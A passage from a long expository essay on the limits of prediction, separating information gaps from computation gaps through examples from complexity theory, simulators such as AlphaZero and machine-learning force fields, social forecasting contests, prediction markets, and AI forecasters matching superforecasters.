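Matrix multiplication has had both. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and researchers spent more than 50 years lowering the exponent. The table is based on Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, with step counts calculated for n = 10,000. The counts leave out constant factors, which can be very large.

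| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

Many researchers expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2, since just writing down the answer takes n² steps. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that it can't go below 9/4, or 2.25. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to make certain networks smaller than a separate theorem allows. These networks test whether the items in a list are all different. The proof also shows that, for each n, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. Maier doesn't expect practical computing to change, because the results describe how the number of steps grows for very large tables.

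The weeks between the two results show the difference between a limit on one method and a limit on all methods. After the October algorithm appeared, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that its kind of argument could never do better than 9/4. Another approach might still have done so, until the November proof ruled that out. For the hidden clique, there are limits on several families of methods but still no general one.

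The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to compute approximate answers. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes its proof, which was among 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better answers than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing 88% for every network is NP-hard. Accepting an approximate answer, another of Gwern's escape routes, therefore helps with these problems only up to a certain accuracy.

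This floor depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved but widely believed claim that NP-hard problems have no fast method. It also applies only to guarantees that cover every network, so a program may do much better on the networks people meet in practice. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't settle the hidden clique problem, which is about typical random networks.

The proven lower bound on the number of steps a problem needs can also be far below what any known method takes. The permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants can be computed quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both lower bounds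 grow much more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method takes about 2^n steps, so a far better algorithm for the permanent could still exist.

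## Using known rules and simulators in place of observation

People who know the rules of a process can often calculate what they would otherwise have to measure or wait for. When the calculation would take too much computing, they can measure instead, as engineers do with a wind tunnel.

Before Newton, astronomers could find out when a comet would return only by watching the sky. Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravitation and old records of a comet's path to predict that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues then spent months calculating how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, about a month earlier. Because Clairaut had the law and the old records, he could improve the prediction mainly by doing more arithmetic, without waiting for more sightings.

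Evidence that establishes a law raises V(ideal), the best expected payoff the evidence allows, towards V(known). This shrinks the information gap, and most of the remaining shortfall is a computation gap.

### Four conditions

A simulator is a program that produces the outcomes of actions from known or learned rules, without acting in the world. A simulated experiment may look like an observation, but it is a calculation, so it can't add information about the world. It can still replace a real observation under four conditions:

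1. The rules are correct, at least to the accuracy that the decision needs.
2. The user knows the starting state accurately enough, which rules out distant forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather.
3. The user can afford to run the program for as many steps as the question requires.
4. Someone has compared the program's results with reality in similar cases and measured the error.

If the program needs too much computation, a faster machine or a better method may help. If the rules or the starting state are wrong, more computing only makes the wrong answer more precise. A user who has never compared the results with reality can't tell which problem they have. If the process involves chance, such as a roll of dice, a correct simulator gives the odds, but only observation reveals the actual roll.

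### Proofs and board games

Mathematics needs the least observation, because a proof starts from axioms that mathematicians accept. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It used no measurements, so an ideal reasoner who accepted those axioms would already have known the answer. The proof also draws on earlier published theorems, but these are the results of reasoning that the ideal reasoner could have redone.

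A correct formal proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already checked. Several proof-checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof.

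Checking a proof can take much less computation than finding one. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and one of Rubinstein's checks ran it through six proof checkers in five hours. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computation the search took. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), Grey Enlightenment argues that computing power was central to the search and complains that Alpöge hadn't disclosed the amount. The axioms also leave some mathematical statements undecided, and no amount of calculation from the axioms will prove or disprove them.

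In chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), the rules of the game are enough. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero no examples of human play. It learned by repeating three steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win.
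2. A search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and chooses moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the result and to the moves the search preferred.

Each of AlphaZero's training games was an experiment in a simulator with no error, because the simulator used the actual rules of chess. With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. Its full chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). It then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish. More computation during play also helped AlphaZero, which gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

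AlphaZero's self-play worked because both players can see the whole board. In poker, no amount of self-play could reveal the opponents' hidden cards. AlphaZero's knowledge was also specific to each set of rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But some tests are harder to run than others. Testing a proof or a chess move takes only computing, while testing a drug or an alloy takes a laboratory, unless a simulator is good enough to replace it.

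### Protein shapes learned from experiments

Protein structure prediction needed many measurements in addition to a set of rules. Laboratories have measured protein shapes since the 1950s. They have to make enough of the protein, purify it and find suitable conditions, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that the work can fail at any stage. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the public archive held just over 180,000 structures for about 55,000 proteins when biologists knew almost 220 million protein sequences.

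AlphaFold 2, introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), learns from those structures and also compares the sequences of related proteins, because positions that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that it scored 244.0 in the 2020 round of CASP, an international prediction contest, while the runner-up scored 92.1. According to *Where to From Here?*, about 70% of AlphaFold 2's predictions in that round matched or exceeded experimental accuracy. Researchers still compare its predictions with new experimental structures to find out where it is reliable (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*).

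By August 2026 AlphaFold had largely done the job its makers built it for. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that Google DeepMind had broken up the team and outside researchers were carrying on the work. In May, a newer system called ESMFold2 had produced a far larger atlas of predicted structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). At the latest CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in Rome, a Chinese team won several categories, including overall accuracy on single proteins. The improvement came from both data and computing. Mao and Yang (2026) explain in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system uses more evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs side by side on a supercomputer and picks the best of their candidate structures.

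General-purpose language models can now also predict some protein structures. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and attributed such models' success to memorized biological data. If that is right, these models also depend on laboratory measurements.

### Simulated minerals and real ones

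Materials scientists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons but can rarely solve them exactly. The usual approximation, density functional theory (DFT), is still slow, so researchers train faster programs to imitate it. These programs, called machine-learning force fields, estimate the force on each atom, move all the atoms a tiny step and repeat. Developers mostly test them against more DFT results, which shows how well they imitate DFT but not how well they match real materials.

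*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six force fields with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Each mineral was simulated for 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after a settling period. A run failed if it broke down or if a predicted property was wrong by more than 100%. Two force fields completed every run, and two failed more than 85% of the time. The best four had average density errors of about 10% or less, but practical work requires no more than 2 to 3%. Two newer force fields with much more training data also completed every run, but their density errors were still 5.3% and 6.9%.

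The researchers could separate two sources of error for ten minerals. On average, DFT's densities were wrong by 2.5% and the force fields' by 5.2%, so running the slower DFT calculation would have removed about half the error. Removing the rest would take a better approximation to the equations or a measurement.

Accuracy on one property was a poor guide to accuracy on another. The force field ORB was among the most accurate for density, but its errors on the coefficients that describe a mineral's stiffness were above 80%.

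Living cells are further from meeting the four conditions. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule, and biologists haven't measured most of the reaction rates that a complete simulation would need.

### How simulators mislead

A simulator leaves out whatever its makers didn't know about or chose to ignore, and running it for longer can't reveal what was left out. Clairaut's calculation omitted Uranus and Neptune, which nobody had discovered yet. The force fields were trained on calculations for atoms at absolute zero, and Mannan and colleagues say this training misses effects such as expansion with heat.

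Errors also grow outside the range of the data behind the simulator. Oxides dominate the force fields' training data, and the force fields had low errors for bonds with oxygen but much larger ones for rarely seen pairs of elements. Small errors early in a run were a poor guide to whether it would later break down, so users had no warning. Anyone who moves to a new kind of material therefore needs new measurements. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Force Fields for Molecular Dynamics* (July 2026) called the reliability of such force fields for lunar minerals unverified, and checked six force fields against crystal measurements.

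A simulator's errors do more harm when it is used to search for the best design, because the search tends to select designs whose quality the simulator overestimates. Suppose the true strengths of some candidate alloys follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The table shows the average results when an engineer picks the alloy with the highest predicted strength.

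| Alloys simulated | Predicted strength of the chosen alloy | Its true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 123 |
| 100,000 | 162 | 131 |

Longer searches find stronger alloys, but the overestimate grows from 11 points to 31. An engineer who knew the size of the errors could correct for this by halving each alloy's predicted advantage over the average. But if the simulator is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, a long search will mostly find those mistakes, and may choose an alloy no better than one picked at random. Engineers usually guard against this by making and measuring the most promising candidates, then using the results to correct the simulator before searching again.

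### Replaying a simulated world

History happens only once, so nobody can observe how often an event would have occurred if chance had gone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by studying forecasts of Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. As Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers can replay a game as often as they like to see the whole distribution of outcomes, or load an old save and change one thing to measure its effect.

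*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the institute's benchmark, in which a forecaster reads a report on a game saved at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the forecasts.

The current version scores each forecast against a single continuation, but Lee and colleagues propose replaying each save many times with different random numbers. Suppose an event happens in 700 of 1,000 replays, so its probability p is about 0.7. For a forecast f,

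expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term, here 0.21, is the error that remains even for someone who knows the whole saved game. A forecast of 90% adds 0.04. A single continuation couldn't separate these two parts of the error, because the forecast would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. Some of the extra 0.04 may be an information gap, since the report leaves out details of the saved game. To isolate the computation gap, researchers would have to replay many different saves that fit the same report.

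The existing scores suggest a computation gap. Nine AI models averaged Brier scores of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and an ideal reasoner would never expect to do worse than that. The models answered questions about the present state of the game almost perfectly, so they hadn't simply misread the reports. But the questions came from only 11 games, so bad luck may explain part of the result, and newer models may do better.

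Lee and colleagues also changed saved games, by switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. When they told the nine models about the change, each model's forecasts moved closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game.

These results don't measure how well Freeciv matches the real world. The game's rules are fixed and its computer-controlled players follow set rules, so forecasting what they do may take different skills from forecasting what people do. The ranking of 30 models in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with their ranking on a benchmark of real events, so the game is at best a partial guide to how well models forecast them.

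### How much physics could a few pictures reveal?

AlphaZero received its rules from people, and AlphaFold learned from a large archive. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that a much stronger reasoner would need far less information. In the story, humanity receives about four million bits from flickering stars and, over many years, works out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The moral is that people use data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

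The argument rests on counting bits. At best, n bits can pick out one of 2^n equally likely hypotheses. Suppose a program for general relativity is 8,000 bits long, and the reasoner halves a program's starting probability for each bit of length. The theory then starts with a probability of 2^−8000, and about 8,000 bits of relevant evidence could make it probable. By comparison, an uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits.

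That count is only an upper limit, because many of the bits may be irrelevant to the question. Pictures change the odds between two laws, A and B, according to

new odds = old odds × (probability of the pictures under A / probability under B).

If both laws predict the same pictures, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were however many bits the pictures contain.

titotal, a computational physicist who wrote a long reply to the passage, argues that a falling apple leaves many laws in this position. The pictures would fit Newton's law, a constant downward force, or a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Later frames add little, because once 20 of them have shown a steady acceleration, the 21st is no surprise.

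The gravitational attraction between objects in view is also far too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly a millionth of a pixel if the picture is a metre wide. titotal's figure is about a tenth of this. A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s with a specially built balance, a heavy ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

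Defenders reply that Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, and that its equations may be simple enough to rank highly. In that case, the ranking depends more on the reasoner's starting assumptions than on the apple. Another defence is that a reasoner could ask which laws allow apples and grass to exist. But titotal showed pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that programs containing neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's had generated both. A reasoner that deduced either law from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

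Even the people in the story need more observations. A second set of pictures rules out one of their two leading theories, and a third forces a major revision of the other.

The bit count makes it plausible that people leave much of their data unused, but it can't show that a particular data set identifies a law. That depends on whether rival laws would have produced different data. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about a hundredth of a degree per century in the orbit of Mercury, and by less than a thousandth of a degree in how far the Sun bends passing starlight. Astronomers could detect these differences with telescopes, but not with a webcam pointed at an apple. titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws from the same experiments far faster than people did. A reasoner that had already thought of both theories would also know which measurement to make first.

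## Estimating the ceiling on social prediction

Clairaut could predict the return of Halley's comet because the same law applies to every comet. Nobody has an equally reliable law for people, so we have to judge how predictable school grades, elections or wars are by looking at past attempts to predict them. When those attempts did badly, the forecasters may have lacked the information they needed, or they may have missed something in the information they had.

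### A contest to predict children's lives

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. Researchers surveyed the families five times between the child's birth and age nine, and again at age 15. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues then used the data for a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information about each family up to age nine, along with the age-15 outcomes for 2,121 families. They had to predict the outcomes for other families, and the organisers kept back 1,591 of these for the final scoring. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that there were 160 teams and six outcomes, including eviction and job loss.

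The organisers scored entries by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of predicting the average for everyone),

so a perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who gives every child the average gets 0. The best R² for school grades was 0.19, as Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, recount. The winning model's typical error was therefore only 10% smaller than the error from giving every child the same grade.

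Salganik's 2020 report on the contest also compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, so thousands of extra variables added very little. This suggests a limit on prediction but doesn't prove one, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families.

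### Splitting the remaining error

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected error of any such forecast into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E(Y|X) − f(X))²].

Here Y is the child's result, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is the irreducible error, which measures how much results differ among children with identical survey records. The second is the learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from the true average result for those children.

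Suppose half the children with a certain record get an average grade of 2.5 and the other half get 3.5, so the true average is 3.0, but a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The total error is 0.29, of which 0.5² = 0.25 is irreducible error and 0.2² = 0.04 is learning error, the only part a better model could remove.

Learning error is only partly a computation gap. Better analysis would remove some of it, but even an ideal reasoner with 2,121 cases would be unsure of the true averages, and only data on more families would remove the rest. Adding survey questions lowers the irreducible error but can raise the learning error, because there are more patterns to estimate from the same children. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 quantities to estimate.

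The lookup table used to measure the ceiling for lotteries can't be used here because it needs many cases with identical facts. Lundberg and colleagues looked for the causes of the error by interviewing 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The lead interviewer didn't know the children's predicted or actual grades. The researchers didn't estimate the size of either part of the error.

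Some of the errors came from events after age nine, which a survey at that age could not have recorded. A boy the researchers call Charles got a grade of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15, in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. Others came from facts that existed at the time but that the survey missed. Lola got 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04, with help from an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt. Hennessey got 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. She had answered on the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but their quarrels had involved physical fights and calls to the police.

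Explanations are easy to find once the result is known. To learn whether studying in a basement predicts bad grades, researchers would also need to know how many children studied in basements and did well. A more informative result of the interviews is that the team found no short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much. Someone who needs better forecasts of this kind would probably gain more by shortening the time between the survey and the outcome.

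### How far a post will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) had a much larger sample than a few thousand families. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they took 852 million Twitter posts that each contained a link and tried to predict how many times other users would repost each one, using only facts available before the post appeared.

Facts about the content gave an R² well below 0.05, even when they included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset with more complete data. Other additions made little difference, and the user's past success alone did almost as well as everything together.

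To find out how much of the remaining error was unavoidable, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which each post had a fixed chance of passing from one user to the next. They could start the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measure how much the results varied. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could not predict that variation.

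When all posts were equally catchy, this ideal forecaster had an R² of 0.93, because most of the differences depended on who had posted. When catchiness varied by 15% between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew exactly how catchy each post was. This is probably because catchier posts sometimes spread enormously, and the size of those rare successes varies greatly. Small errors in estimating catchiness also lowered R². In one set of runs with equally catchy posts, increasing the forecaster's error from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

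These figures are not reliable estimates of the ceiling for Twitter. The ceiling depends on how much posts vary in catchiness, which nobody can observe directly on Twitter, and the simulated network was much simpler than the real one. The real model's R² of 0.48 would be 80% of a ceiling of 0.60, but only 52% of a ceiling of 0.93. The simulation does show that a process can have a low ceiling even when every rule and starting condition is known, so a low R² isn't proof of bad forecasting.

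Forecasters do much better if they wait until a post has begun to spread, because early success tends to bring more success. A marketer who can change a campaign halfway through can use that forecast, but it comes too late for someone choosing what to post.

### Can anyone know that the ceiling has been reached?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible without saying what information the forecaster had. They describe the true outcome as the current prediction plus four other terms: the gain from a better model, the gain from measuring the outcome better, the gain from better or additional facts about the case, and pure chance. Only chance would remain after every possible improvement, and it can't be measured separately because nobody knows which improvements are still to come.

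An apparent ceiling on prediction can rise when researchers use unconventional data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. According to its title, predictions from the essays came close to, or beat, those based on genes or expert assessment. The essays had existed for decades before language models could read them in bulk. The improvement came from computation for a researcher who already had the archive, but from new information for one who had only survey answers.

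Yan and Rahal also note that the ceiling depends on what is being predicted. It is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third election from now, and predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

The objection is right about absolute limits, but Lundberg and colleagues had already defined irreducible error relative to the task, so the two sides disagree mainly about wording. A decision-maker usually needs to know whether the evidence at hand, or evidence they could feasibly collect, would support a better forecast, rather than what the absolute limit is.

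There is a simple way to find out that it would. Give the same evidence to two forecasters who work differently, and average their probabilities for each question. For the Brier score, where lower is better,

score of the average = average of the two scores − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4.

If two forecasters have equal records and usually differ by 20 percentage points, neither has reached the ceiling, because the average of their forecasts would beat both. When one says 80% and the other says 60%, the squared error of their 70% average is 0.01 lower than the average of their squared errors, whether or not the event happens. Forecasters who agree may also be below the ceiling, since they may be making the same mistake.

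### Playing against a coin

In one kind of social prediction the ceiling is known exactly, because an opponent has set it. Matching pennies is a game for two players, a hider and a guesser. The hider secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the guesser names a side. The guesser wins 1 if the guess is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the hider chooses heads with probability q and the guesser says heads with probability p, the guesser's expected payoff is

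(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the hider tosses the coin, q is ½, so the second bracket and the expected payoff are both zero, whatever the guesser does. An ideal reasoner expects 0, the same as someone who always says heads, while a guesser who could see the coin would expect 1. The computation gap is therefore 0 and the information gap is 1. No amount of studying the hider's character, history and strategy would raise the guesser's expected payoff.

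This depends on the toss being truly random. After enough rounds, an ideal reasoner could predict a hider who relied on a pseudorandom generator.

Suppose the hider doesn't randomise properly and chooses heads 60% of the time. A guesser who notices can always say heads and expect to win 0.2 a round. People do have such habits. The lookup table's score on people's imitation coin flips implies that a guesser using it could be right at most about 58% of the time. But unlike the weather, a hider can react to being predicted, and one who realises what is happening can switch to tails and start winning.

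The commander with one reserve brigade was in a similar position. Sending it north had an expected payoff of 60 only because, given the reports, the enemy was more likely to take the northern road. If the enemy chose between the roads by tossing a coin, and nobody leaked the result, the best expected payoff would be 50. But an enemy who randomises gives up the advantage of whichever road is better, which is one reason opponents are often partly predictable.

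### Prices and published forecasts

Competition also removes patterns from markets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and now costs 30 cents. A trader who estimates the chance at 40% expects to make 10 cents per contract. But buying pushes up the price, and once it reaches 40 cents, a second trader whose analysis is the same and just as correct can expect no profit. Beating a market that many people have already studied usually takes a fact or a method that they lack.

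ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasts about real events, can be used to measure this. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these entrants can see the market's estimate as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant who copied that estimate would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the due date, a harder standard because the entrants hadn't been given that price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 442 did worse than the price and none clearly did better.

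The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the market estimate. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, which was slightly worse than the market estimate alone. An ideal reasoner wouldn't expect to lose accuracy by adjusting the estimate, so the loss is a computation gap, and the models would have avoided it by copying the estimate unchanged.

A forecast can also change what it describes. Suppose there is normally a 10% chance of a fuel shortage, but drivers fill their tanks when they hear a warning, so publishing a probability f raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.8f. Publishing 10% raises it to 18%, and correcting the forecast to 18% raises it to about 24%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once published, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecaster who knew how drivers react could work this out, but publishing that figure would raise the chance of a shortage from 10%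 to 50%.

It may be impossible to announce an accurate prediction of what an opponent will do. If a commander publicly says which of two roads he expects the enemy to attack along, the enemy can take the other one.

Someone with enough power can make a forecast come true. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Harford (2026) cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that you can be certain where a person will be tomorrow only by controlling them.

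### AI forecasters catch up with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, gathers current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

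The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. It warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that a sports database can settle some of the questions said to need judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but Dominus's figures suggest that its complaint about market prices is serious.

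The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen to −20.03 by the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports −1.25 for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

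These results are consistent with a modest advantage for either the bots or the professionals, since the confidence interval for the spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

### What parity says about the ceiling

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes, they say that these events have a high irreducible error and that human performance is already close to it. If they are right, AI should perform about as well as trained people, at least for a while. But the two would also perform equally well at the moment AI overtook people, if AI were improving while human performance stayed level.

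The next few years should help decide between the two views. If AI systems clearly outperform the best human forecasters on the same questions with the same evidence, people weren't at the ceiling. If the systems stop improving near the human level, the result will be harder to interpret, because many of them start from market prices or human forecasts. A system that only slightly adjusts a price will be about as accurate as the price, even if much better forecasts are possible.

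Metaculus could test this now by averaging the professionals' and bots' forecasts. If the two groups have nearly equal scores but often disagree, the averaging formula guarantees that the average will score better than either. The BIN model could then help show whether the improvement came from less noise or more information.

The distance from a perfect score does not show how much improvement is possible. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on ForecastBench, the best AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. To score 100, a forecaster would have to be certain and right about every event, including those that depend on chance, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.10 is due to chance.

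Some of the error in AI forecasts clearly comes from faults that engineers can fix, rather than from a ceiling on prediction. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can read, and sometimes make mistakes with probability. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he has an interest in the technology, but the faults he describes are specific.

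Parity has also been shown only for the kinds of question tested. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts to compare what would happen under each option.

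### Profits from evidence that nobody had used

Trading profits are a different kind of evidence. If a trader consistently beats a market, the market's prices were not at the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten recounts a meeting with the founder of an AI forecasting company, who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

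The Kalshi figure would be hard to explain by luck if only one person had been betting. At fair prices, a bettor who starts with $35 has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, whatever system they use. But prediction markets have many customers, and those who lose everything don't usually talk about it publicly. The figures also come from the founders themselves.

If the story is true, the profits probably came more from breadth and speed than from deeper judgement. According to Astral Codex Ten, a person may spend hours finding a mispriced market, then be able to stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. De Neufville writes that Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. These documents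 were public, but few forecasters would have read them. Opening one gives a forecaster new information, so part of what looks like better thinking is an easier way of collecting information.

The founder said he couldn't repeat the result because his system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors had entered with similar systems. This is what we would expect if the profits came from evidence that prices didn't yet reflect. The profits show that small, neglected markets had room for improvement, but they are little evidence about markets that many professionals already watch. Harford reports that AI systems did no better or worse than the market on interest-rate decisions.

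### Why forecasts of AI progress were too low

Superforecasters have done unusually badly at predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). A single such event proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but forecasters' errors about AI have mostly been underestimates.

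Todd collects more examples, including one of his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey in December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much steady growth on a logarithmic scale would raise ordinary percentages. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and then adds two points every six months will predict 10%.

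The first mistake was partly an information gap, because there was little data on the faster trend in early 2025 and Todd could only get more by waiting. The second was a computation gap, because he could have made a better forecast from the same figures. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

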